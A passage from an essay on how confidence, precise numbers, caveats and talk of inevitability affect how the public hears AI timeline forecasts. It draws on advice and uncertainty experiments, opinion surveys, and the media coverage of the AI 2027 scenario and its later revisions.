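The researchers then revealed that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident man dropped to 40 per cent among the readers but hardly changed among the viewers, at 67 per cent. A repeat with a different quiz gave much the same result. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since a man who merely looks sure of himself has made no claim that his score could contradict. When a later experiment tied his confident manner to a specific claim, he lost support in the same way.

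Some people who make public predictions about AI name a capability and a year, which others can later hold against them. Some talk about the coming transformation with total assurance but never say what will happen by when, so they may keep the benefit of sounding sure however things turn out.

### Confidence that nobody can check

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could check an adviser. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received advice from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their guesses. Accurate answers earned tickets in a lottery for $100. A confident adviser claimed to be about 95 per cent sure and a hesitant one about 30 per cent, and each kind was either always right or always wrong while the researchers were measuring the effect of confidence. The researchers measured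 influence as

influence = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

so a participant who adopted the advice completely scored 1.

In the first study, 184 people learned the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. They gave the confident adviser who was wrong the lowest rating, 2.23 out of 5, and the hesitant adviser who was wrong 2.84. Influence depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no reliable difference.

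In the second study, some of the 377 participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, others had to give up a lottery ticket to get it, and the rest received no feedback.

| Feedback on accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The gap was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Without feedback, participants followed bad advisers as readily as good ones (0.79 and 0.77). But Sah and colleagues analysed each condition separately, and a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference between the gaps in the top and bottom rows (0.09 and 0.33) falls just short of statistical significance. Confidence clearly persuaded people who could not check it, but it is less certain that feedback weakened the effect.

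Confidence also made people less likely to check their advisers, although the confident advisers most needed checking. When feedback cost a ticket, 53 per cent of people with a hesitant adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident one. People who bought no feedback rated their advisers low on credibility but still moved much further toward the confident ones, so listeners who say they distrust a bold forecaster may be influenced anyway.

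### Why a ten-year forecast escapes correction

Sah and colleagues observe that politicians' and management consultants' predictions are hard to assess because they are too vague, have too many conditions and take too long to test. All of this applies to a forecast made in 2026 that AI will do most office work by 2036. By then many listeners will have forgotten who said it. The speaker may have changed jobs, or may argue that AI does do most office work if the tasks are counted correctly. In the inequality above, p is small, and the speaker gains most of the influence before any loss arrives.

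A probability is even harder to prove wrong. If someone gives office AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and it does not arrive, the forecast was not wrong, because the forecaster considered that outcome more likely. We need a series of forecasts to check whether events given a 40 per cent chance happen about 40 per cent of the time, and someone who makes one ten-year forecast per decade will see only three or four reach their end dates in a career.

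Forecasters also suffer from the lack of feedback. *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a study of how confidence changes with age, points out that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such practice in life. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies, but they don't necessarily get better at it. Someone who has talked about AGI for twenty years may have grown more confident in the same way, and may sincerely believe their own predictions.

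Sceptics benefit from the same delay. Someone who says AI will not do most office work by 2036 can be checked on the same day as an enthusiast who says it will. Someone who says it never will can be proved wrong but not right, and may get credit for decades because the forecast has not yet failed. Forecasters on either side can make their claims easier to check by predicting intermediate steps. Ajeya Cotra could admit within about two months that her forecast for 2026 had been too low, because she had predicted a number that METR regularly publishes.

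Technical knowledge gives a speaker some claim to be believed, but only on some of the questions involved in predicting transformative AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends largely on non-technical assumptions, such as whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and how technologies normally develop. They also distinguish people who regard a transformation as certain from those who, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, regard it as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. An engineer may have excellent grounds for confidence about next year's model, but a confident forecast about the economy of 2036 rests on beliefs about history that engineers have no special training to assess.

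### Confident advisers, uncertain advice

Forecasters may not need to claim certainty to win trust. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants predicted uncertain events, mostly that day's basketball or baseball games, with the help of advice. The researchers took the advice on games from well-calibrated betting markets and varied its wording.

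Participants thought less of advisers who began "I am not sure but", and more of those who began "I am very confident that". They did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's summary of the paper, they preferred "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" to the flat statement that the Cubs would win. "I am 57 per cent confident" did about as well as the flat statement, and "will probably win" did worse. Asked to choose, more than four in five participants picked an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who gave certainties.

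*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports a second series of studies, on whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people first made their own forecasts, mostly of sports scores, and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some saw a single number, such as 45 points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75 per cent chance of between 30 and 60 points. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and in 11 of the studies they were more likely to follow the adviser when they saw a range, though the difference was not always statistically reliable. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people who know the world is uncertain find a range more credible, and that the range shows some of them that their own guess is implausible. A reader who vaguely expects AGI in 2100 might similarly reconsider after learning that a forecaster sees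 an 80 per cent chance of it arriving between 2029 and 2050.

These results are compatible with the stock-adviser experiments if people want an adviser who seems to have mastered the subject. Someone who says "There is a 40 per cent chance by 2030" admits just as much doubt about the outcome as someone who says "I'm not sure, but maybe 2030", but the first statement can sound calculated while the second sounds like a guess.

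This may not fully apply to AI. Sports fans have seen many favourites lose, so they recognise a prediction stated as certain as bluster, but people who don't know how predictable AI is may not. In one study, the preference for stated chances was also stronger when the chances were high, and many AI forecasts concern chances well below 50%.

Audiences also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. Price and Stone had earlier found signs of the opposite among students, with those who most enjoyed thinking leaning more toward the overconfident adviser. The findings may conflict because enjoying thinking is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression.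 Forecasters therefore can't safely assume that an educated audience will see through overconfidence.

### Precise numbers as a signal

Precise numbers can also make a speaker seem confident. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed people answers to numerical questions, some exact ("2,611 miles") and some round ("2,600 miles"). According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants judged those who gave exact answers to be more confident. In a second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods after audience members suggested figures such as "$60" or "$63". When choosing audience members to advise them in later rounds, participants preferred those who had given more precise figures.

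Listeners' preference for precise numbers has some basis. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information beyond people's stated confidence. But a speaker can add digits without knowing anything more, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans may do so. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* also cites earlier work suggesting that a precise number loses its appeal when listeners think the precision is unwarranted.

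AI researchers often state a percentage chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Someone who says 10 per cent is expressing doubt that the catastrophe will happen and, at the same time, apparent confidence that its chance can be estimated. The figure conceals how firm the estimate is. One researcher may have several arguments that all point to about 10 per cent. Another may be torn between a theory that implies 1 per cent and one that implies 19, and report the average:

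½ × 1% + ½ × 19% = 10%

New evidence could change the second researcher's estimate a lot and the first's hardly at all, but an audience hears the same number from both. Saying "11.3 per cent" would probably impress some listeners more, while others would find it absurd because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a decimal place. The experiments on mileages and prices don't show which reaction would be more common, because they used questions with answers that somebody could look up.

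A forecast of "2027" should sound better informed than one of "the late 2020s" because it is more precise, but it is also easier to disprove. A sweeping assurance without a date also helps a forecaster at first, without exposing them to being proved wrong later.

### A direct test of AI dates

The experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang is the most direct test of whether a nearer date for transformative AI alarms people more. In March 2024, participants read that AI could replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. The texts attributed the prediction to experts and named jobs including programming, legal work, teaching and nursing.

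Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including retraining, a universal basic income, more money for AI research and limits on automation.

Menon and Zhang started from construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. A threat two years away should therefore feel more pressing than one 36 years away. The results gave this little support:

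- **Expected dates:** Participants who read about rapid progress put automation somewhat earlier, but UC Merced's account of the study says that their views on when jobs would go did not change meaningfully.
- **Worry:** Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The three texts together raised concern about technological unemployment modestly.
- **Policy:** The texts made no reliable difference to support for any of the main policies, whether the researchers looked at the dates separately or together.

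The university's account also says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. This conflicts with its own statement about the 2060 group and with the researchers' abstract. The abstract, which UC Merced published separately, is more reliable.

The researchers suggest that the 2060 date may have worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They did not test how beliefs about the credibility of expert forecasts affected the answers, and they list this as a limitation.

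Chance could also have produced the pattern. With about 610 people per group, the average for a text's group had to differ from the control group's by about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the 2060 text had a hypothetical effect of 0.12 and the other two had effects of 0.10, only the 2060 effect would be significant, even though a study of this size could not reliably distinguish 0.12 from 0.10. Combining the three texts lowers the threshold to about 0.09, which helps explain how they could have a significant effect together when two of them showed none alone. To establish that the 2060 text was special, the researchers would need to show that its effect differed reliably from those of the 2026 and 2030 texts.

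The firmer finding is that bringing the predicted date forward by 30 years or more did not make people much more worried or change what they wanted governments to do. This result gives no support to campaigners who expect an early date to rouse the public. Menon and Zhang varied the date but not how sure the experts sounded, so the experiment does not show how confidence affects readers. Participants also read only one short text, at a time when AI could do much less than it can now.

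### When the public expects advanced AI

Whether a date seems credible depends partly on what people already expected, and survey results on those expectations vary widely. *When Will AI Transform Society?*, the Swedish survey mentioned earlier, asked in 2024 whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
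| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI that does all jobs as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

According to the survey's abstract, Swedes projected AGI more than 20 years ahead, but the survey's own figures show that respondents disagreed mainly about whether AI would ever do all jobs as well as people, and only secondarily about when. Most thought it never would. Of those who thought it would, nearly half expected it within ten years.

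More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job. These views can be consistent, since a superintelligent machine might still be unable to do some physical work, such as fitting a boiler. But many people may have been answering from a general feeling about each phrase. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect superintelligence slightly later, though the correlation was weak (0.14).

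American surveys suggest much higher expectations. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 polling, reported in *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median estimate was that superintelligence was five years away. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults by the American communications firm Bryson Gillette, found that 75 per cent thought companies would develop AI as capable as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. It also found that 67 per cent expected superhuman AI, though respondents agreed less about dates.

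Most of the gap between 28 and 75 per cent probably comes from differences between the polls rather than national character. The Swedes had to consider computers and robots that could do all types of jobs, which is a far higher bar than a wide range of expert tasks. The Americans were polled a year later and read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI. They also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks, but few respondents agreed that the step would be quick. Like Menon and Zhang's participants, most seem to have read an expert view about speed without adopting it.

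Comparisons between the public and experts also depend on how the question is worded. The 2,778 AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and even odds by 2047 when asked about tasks, but even odds only by 2116 when asked about occupations. The Swedish researchers think their own question was closer to the one about occupations, and by that comparison the Swedish public is not obviously more sceptical than the experts. In April 2025, by contrast, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a first general AI system was 2031.

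The formats also differ, because experts gave probabilities while Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not". If every Swede had put the chance at 40 per cent, all of them could sensibly have answered "will not", and the survey would have shown that nobody expected it. Polls that ask for a probability by a stated year would allow a fairer comparison.

The American figures are also relevant to Menon and Zhang's suggestion about credibility. If the typical American in 2023 expected general AI within two years, a forecast for 2026 should not have seemed far-fetched in March 2024. Perhaps people gave pollsters short dates without much conviction, or perhaps they expected the technology soon but thought employers would take decades to replace teachers and nurses with it. A new experiment could test this by asking participants, after the questions about worry, how believable they found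 the date.

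## Caveats and what becomes of them

Most forecasters who publish a date for transformative AI qualify it somewhere with a caveat, such as a hedge, a range, a condition or a footnote. Forecasters often fear that caveats will make audiences trust them less, while critics suspect that caveats mainly protect the forecaster. Experiments suggest that specific caveats do little to reduce trust. The larger problem is that people who repeat a forecast often leave out its caveats.

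### What caveats do

Forecasters could qualify the claim about office AI in at least five ways:

| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Widen the range | AI able to do most office work will probably arrive between 2028 and 2045. |
| State a condition | If progress keeps its recent pace, such AI will exist by 2030. |
| Lower the probability | There is a 40 per cent chance that such AI will exist by 2030. |
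| Disclaim authority | I'm an economist, not an engineer, but I expect such AI by 2030. |
| Protect the author | This is only a scenario, but in it such AI exists by 2030. |

Ranges, conditions and probabilities change the forecast itself. A condition is the hardest of these to interpret, because listeners also need to know how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives office AI a 60 per cent chance by 2030 if progress keeps its pace and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, and considers the two cases equally likely. The overall chance is

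0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

A forecaster might give transformative AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date if progress doesn't slow, but only a 40 per cent chance overall. A listener who forgets the "if" will remember 60 per cent instead of 40. The condition also gives the forecaster an excuse if the AI fails to arrive, because they can say that progress slowed.

A forecaster who disclaims authority leaves the predicted date unchanged and tells listeners to give it less weight, without saying how much less. Protective caveats may be written for a different reader. A 1995 American law shields companies from some investor lawsuits over "forward-looking statements" if meaningful warnings accompany them, so a company's lawyers write those warnings with a court in mind. A sentence about risk in a chief executive's otherwise hopeful essay may serve a similar purpose.

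A caveat such as "This is only a scenario" often both informs readers and protects the writer. One way to judge such a caveat is to check whether it affects the rest of the text. A writer who really regards 2030 as one possible arrival date among several will usually discuss what people should do if transformative AI arrives in 2040.

### What readers hear in "likely" and "could"

Many forecasters express probability in words, and people disagree widely about what the words mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance.

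The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tries to prevent this by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, for both high and low probabilities, and they varied with people's views on climate change. Giving participants the IPCC's table of definitions helped little, but printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence helped more. Budescu and a larger team found the same pattern in a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, published in 2014.

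If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, an enthusiast who calls office AI "very likely" by 2030 and a sceptic who calls it "very unlikely" will both sound less sure than they intended. Either could avoid this by adding a number.

"Could" is harder to interpret because, taken literally, it only rules out impossibility. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found in 2013 that people tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a set, such as the longest life of any battery in a batch. Yet people who read such statements think the outcome fairly probable. A forecaster who says that AI could do most office work by 2030 may therefore be describing the fastest case while readers take it for a probable one, so the caveat may do little to lower their expectations.

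### Whether caveats cost trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a figure less. In the first of four online experiments, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment figure was 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that number, and some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

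The table combines the four experiments. It shows how far each caveat changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

| Caveat | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust in the number only slightly and did not measurably reduce trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust more, but it also contained less information. The range implied an error of at most about 5 per cent, while the verbal statement left readers to guess the size of the error. Those readers judged the figure much more uncertain than readers of the range did, which is a reasonable response to a vague warning. The result is therefore stronger evidence against giving vague warnings than against expressing uncertainty in words.

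Adding a single hedging word such as "estimated" before a number did not reduce readers' trust, but it did not make them think the number was less certain either. A forecaster who writes "an estimated arrival date of 2030" may have told readers almost nothing about the uncertainty.

van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did. In a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that a range around Covid-19 figures slightly reduced trust in the figures and did not affect trust in their source.

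People disagree more than these averages show. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies of environmental risks found that 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Caveats in words can increase trust. In 2008 the communication researcher Jakob Jensen gave 601 people news articles about cancer research, some of which reported the studies' limitations. Participants trusted the scientists and the journalists more when the articles included limitations, especially when the study's own scientists had raised them. This result seems to conflict with the finding on statements in words, but Jensen's caveats described particular weaknesses in a study, whereas the phrase "could be somewhat higher or lower" gave no reason for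 doubt.

All these experiments concerned present facts or completed research. The closest evidence on forecasts is Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people were at least as willing to follow advice that gave a range as advice that didn't. But that advice was about sports scores, which have fairly narrow ranges, and a forecaster who gives 2029 to 2050 for AGI may seem to be admitting ignorance. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Readers may also know too little about AI forecasting to judge whether a range is unusually wide, but they can see that 2029 and 2050 are 21 years apart.

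### From paper to press release to newspaper

Most people learn of a forecast from someone else's summary, which may leave out its caveats. Health news provides the best evidence on what happens to caveats in summaries, because researchers can compare a scientific paper with its press release and the resulting news stories.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases from 20 British universities and 668 related news stories. The advice to readers was more direct than in the paper in 40 per cent of the relevant releases, and the claim about cause and effect was stronger in 33 per cent. The exaggeration was often already in the press release that journalists received.

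The team then added 534 press releases from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found caveats in only 14 per cent of releases that reported a correlation. When the release had a caveat, so did 46 per cent of the news stories, compared with 10 per cent when it had none. Journalists covered 63 per cent of the releases with caveats and 47 per cent of those without. For health advice, the figures were 48 and 56 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

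These are correlations, so the caveats may not have caused the difference. Press officers who include caveats may also write better releases in other ways, and journalists might ignore caveats if every release had them. But the data don't support the belief that caveats drive journalists away. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, later reported that press officers had become less likely to overstate causes, so the practice can change.

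Even when the release contained a caveat, only 46 per cent of the stories included one. If every retelling kept caveats at that rate, 21 per cent would survive two retellings and 10 per cent would survive three. The real rate for AI forecasts could be higher or lower, since none of these studies followed a claim past the first news story.

### A footnote to *AI 2027*

The dispute over *AI 2027* began with a caveat that most readers apparently missed. In January 2024, when work on the first draft began, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. By February 2025 it had moved to 2028, largely because of an argument that Eli Lifland and a colleague had been developing. The team kept the story in 2027 but disclosed in the first footnote that their median was somewhat later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode", as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Analyzing a critique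 of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. This invented forecast shows how they can differ:

| Year of arrival | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% |
| 2029 | 10% |
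| 2030 to 2039 | 30% |
| Later or never | 18% |

The mode is 2027, although the forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that the AI will arrive in some other year or never. The median is 2029, because the chances up to the end of that year add up to 52 per cent. Forecasts of AGI often have this shape, since an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before now but could arrive decades from now. A journalist who compared last year's mode with this year's median would report a two-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

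In November 2025 Kokotajlo said publicly that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still, at around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed the remark, along with the reply "bro what" from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "timelines keep expanding". He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that AGI is near, complained about the scenario's title, and some critics wanted the authors to change it or retract the scenario.

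On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario's opening page. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

### The delayed doomsday

The note did not prevent a second round of confusion. After the authors released a new forecasting model at the end of December, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The *Guardian*'s story, which other papers reprinted, appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The headline kept "possible", which qualified the destruction, but did not indicate that the original date had been uncertain. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) left out even "possible", describing a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was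 rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End".

The AI Futures Project responded later in January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which listed three errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that AI 2027's authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the mode of the old forecast with figures from the new model that were not modes. Some presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

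The second error was easy to make, because the new model's headline date came from setting every input to its median and was not a median either. To see why this can mislead, suppose that two obstacles stand between today's AI and AGI, and that each will take 1, 2 or 9 years to overcome, with equal chances. The median for each is 2 years, so setting both to their medians gives 4 years. But in five of the nine equally likely combinations, the total is at least 10 years, so the true median is 10.

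The clarification included a table of modes, medians and model outputs, and a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. By AGI they meant AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. These are some of the entries:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
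| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland's had moved earlier by 29 years between 2021 and the scenario's publication.

The correction did not reach everyone who had seen the mistake. As late as October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January, a delay of seven years and almost three times the real one. The same article also dropped sceptics' caveats. It cited a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but the second sentence of its short description begins "Experts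 agree". About a quarter of those surveyed had not called scaling unlikely to work, and doubting current methods is different from predicting a late date.

### Who was at fault

The authors had disclosed the difference between mode and median before anyone complained. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended them in *AI 144 thanks for the models*, arguing that they had reported what they believed and then openly changed their minds, as critics should want forecasters to do. By his account, they had put the chance of powerful AI by 2027 at roughly 30 per cent, with Kokotajlo at about 40. A forecaster has nothing to retract if a 30 per cent chance later falls to 20. Mowshowitz also pointed out that changing the dates in an old scenario would confuse readers more than leaving them alone.

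Critics argue that the caveat was not prominent enough. *AI 2027* has the year in its title and the caveat in a footnote, which people leave out when they repeat the title. Its wide readership included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo has since written that a title without a year, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better. In the January clarification, the authors also conceded that they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. Mowshowitz thought it fair to ask for a more prominent note that included the actual numbers.

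Both sides are right, but about different mistakes. Journalists compared a mode with something else and attributed one author's assumptions to another, and they could have avoided both mistakes by asking. The authors were responsible for the impression that they had predicted 2027. Sumner and colleagues' results suggest that a caveat has a fair chance of reaching the public if it is in the text journalists work from, which here was the title and opening paragraphs. A subtitle such as "our most likely year, at about 30 per cent" would have made the title less memorable, but it might have reached the public when the footnote did not.

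### The forecasts move again

The revisions changed direction soon after the January headlines. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Within five months, Krishnan's remark that timelines "keep expanding" was no longer true of these forecasters. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

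A much larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

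Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a large acceleration from AI by November below 4 per cent. A well-calibrated forecaster will be surprised that much about once in 25 forecasts, so one case doesn't prove that their ranges were too narrow, but it does show that readers shouldn't treat a published range as the limit of what could happen.

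In July the group had also published a proposal called *AI 2040*. The group wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until that year, but someone who saw only the two titles could easily conclude that the forecast had slipped by 13 years. The full title of the November update ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast in the text assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but the title omits this condition.

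## The language of inevitability

A forecast that holds only if nobody slows AI development becomes a much stronger claim when someone repeats it without the condition. It then sounds as though transformative AI will arrive whatever governments do. Some people do believe that, and they usually call its arrival "inevitable".

### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls AI for office work inevitable may mean that it is possible, that somebody will build it, or that no collective choice could stop or shape it. A working prototype would prove that it is possible. Whether somebody will build it also depends on who has the money and the motive. Whether collective choice could stop or shape it depends on what happens when people try to restrain a technology. Speakers often assert this last claim after giving evidence only for the other two.

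A simple calculation shows how far apart the second and third claims can be. Suppose ten companies could build such AI this decade, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If one company drops out, the chance falls only to 96 per cent, so its managers can fairly say that somebody else will build the technology anyway. But if a treaty cut every company's chance to 3 per cent, the result would be

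1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

"If we don't, they will" can therefore be true of each company and false of all of them together.

The third claim is an instance of technological determinism. *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2024) describes this as the belief that technology is the main driver of social change and develops along a single fixed path, independently of human action. A historian can reject determinism and still think that technology changes societies a great deal.

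### Sentences without people

"AI will replace junior lawyers" leaves out the law firms that would make the decision. "Law firms will replace junior lawyers with AI" describes the same event, but readers may wonder whether the firms should do it and whether regulators should let them. Writers often choose the first version only because it is shorter, not to deny that firms have a choice, just as someone who writes that the car changed American cities isn't denying that voters paid for the roads.

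Some metaphors also leave out the people who make the decisions. Nobody steers a wave, so those in its way can only ride it or get out of the water. A train runs on a fixed track, and its passengers choose only whether to board. But a writer can use such a metaphor without accepting what it implies. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called his 2023 book on AI and biotechnology *The Coming Wave*, but argued in it that people must find a way to contain both technologies.

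People who say "If we don't, they will" mention human actors but treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. Tacheva and colleagues point out that the rival is often an enemy nation, which makes an agreement seem hopeless before anyone has proposed one. They analysed more than 1,200 items, including company statements, policy briefs and news stories, and concluded that such language limits what people can imagine. Analysing texts can show that the language is common, but not that it limits readers' imagination.

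Tacheva and colleagues found that critics of AI also call it unstoppable. Sceptics use the language of inevitability too when they say that the AI bubble is bound to burst, as if investors' decisions could not affect the outcome.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends naming the people and institutions behind AI. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also advises writers to distinguish AI from human thinking, on the grounds that this reduces fatalism. The institute's survey experiments, described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), involved 7,867 American adults and included questions about whether society could realistically reduce bias in AI. The experiments support the advice only indirectly, because someone might well believe that society can reduce bias in AI and still believe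 that nothing can stop AI from taking over office work.

### Two chief executives' essays

In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett compared the two and argued that both make AGI seem inevitable and the companies building it seem indispensable.

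Barkett treats the essays as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, introduced the concept in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Their 2015 book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. An imaginary differs from a forecast because it includes a view of how people ought to live, and from a private hope because institutions adopt it and act on it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies the concept to three groups in the debate over AI governance. Barkett applies it to companies, which, unlike governments, don't answer to voters for the futures they promote.

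Barkett identifies four moves that the essays share:

| Move | Example from Altman | Example from Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: rejecting the role of prophet, then prophesying | Admits that the story will not be entirely positive, then promises tremendous benefits | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan |
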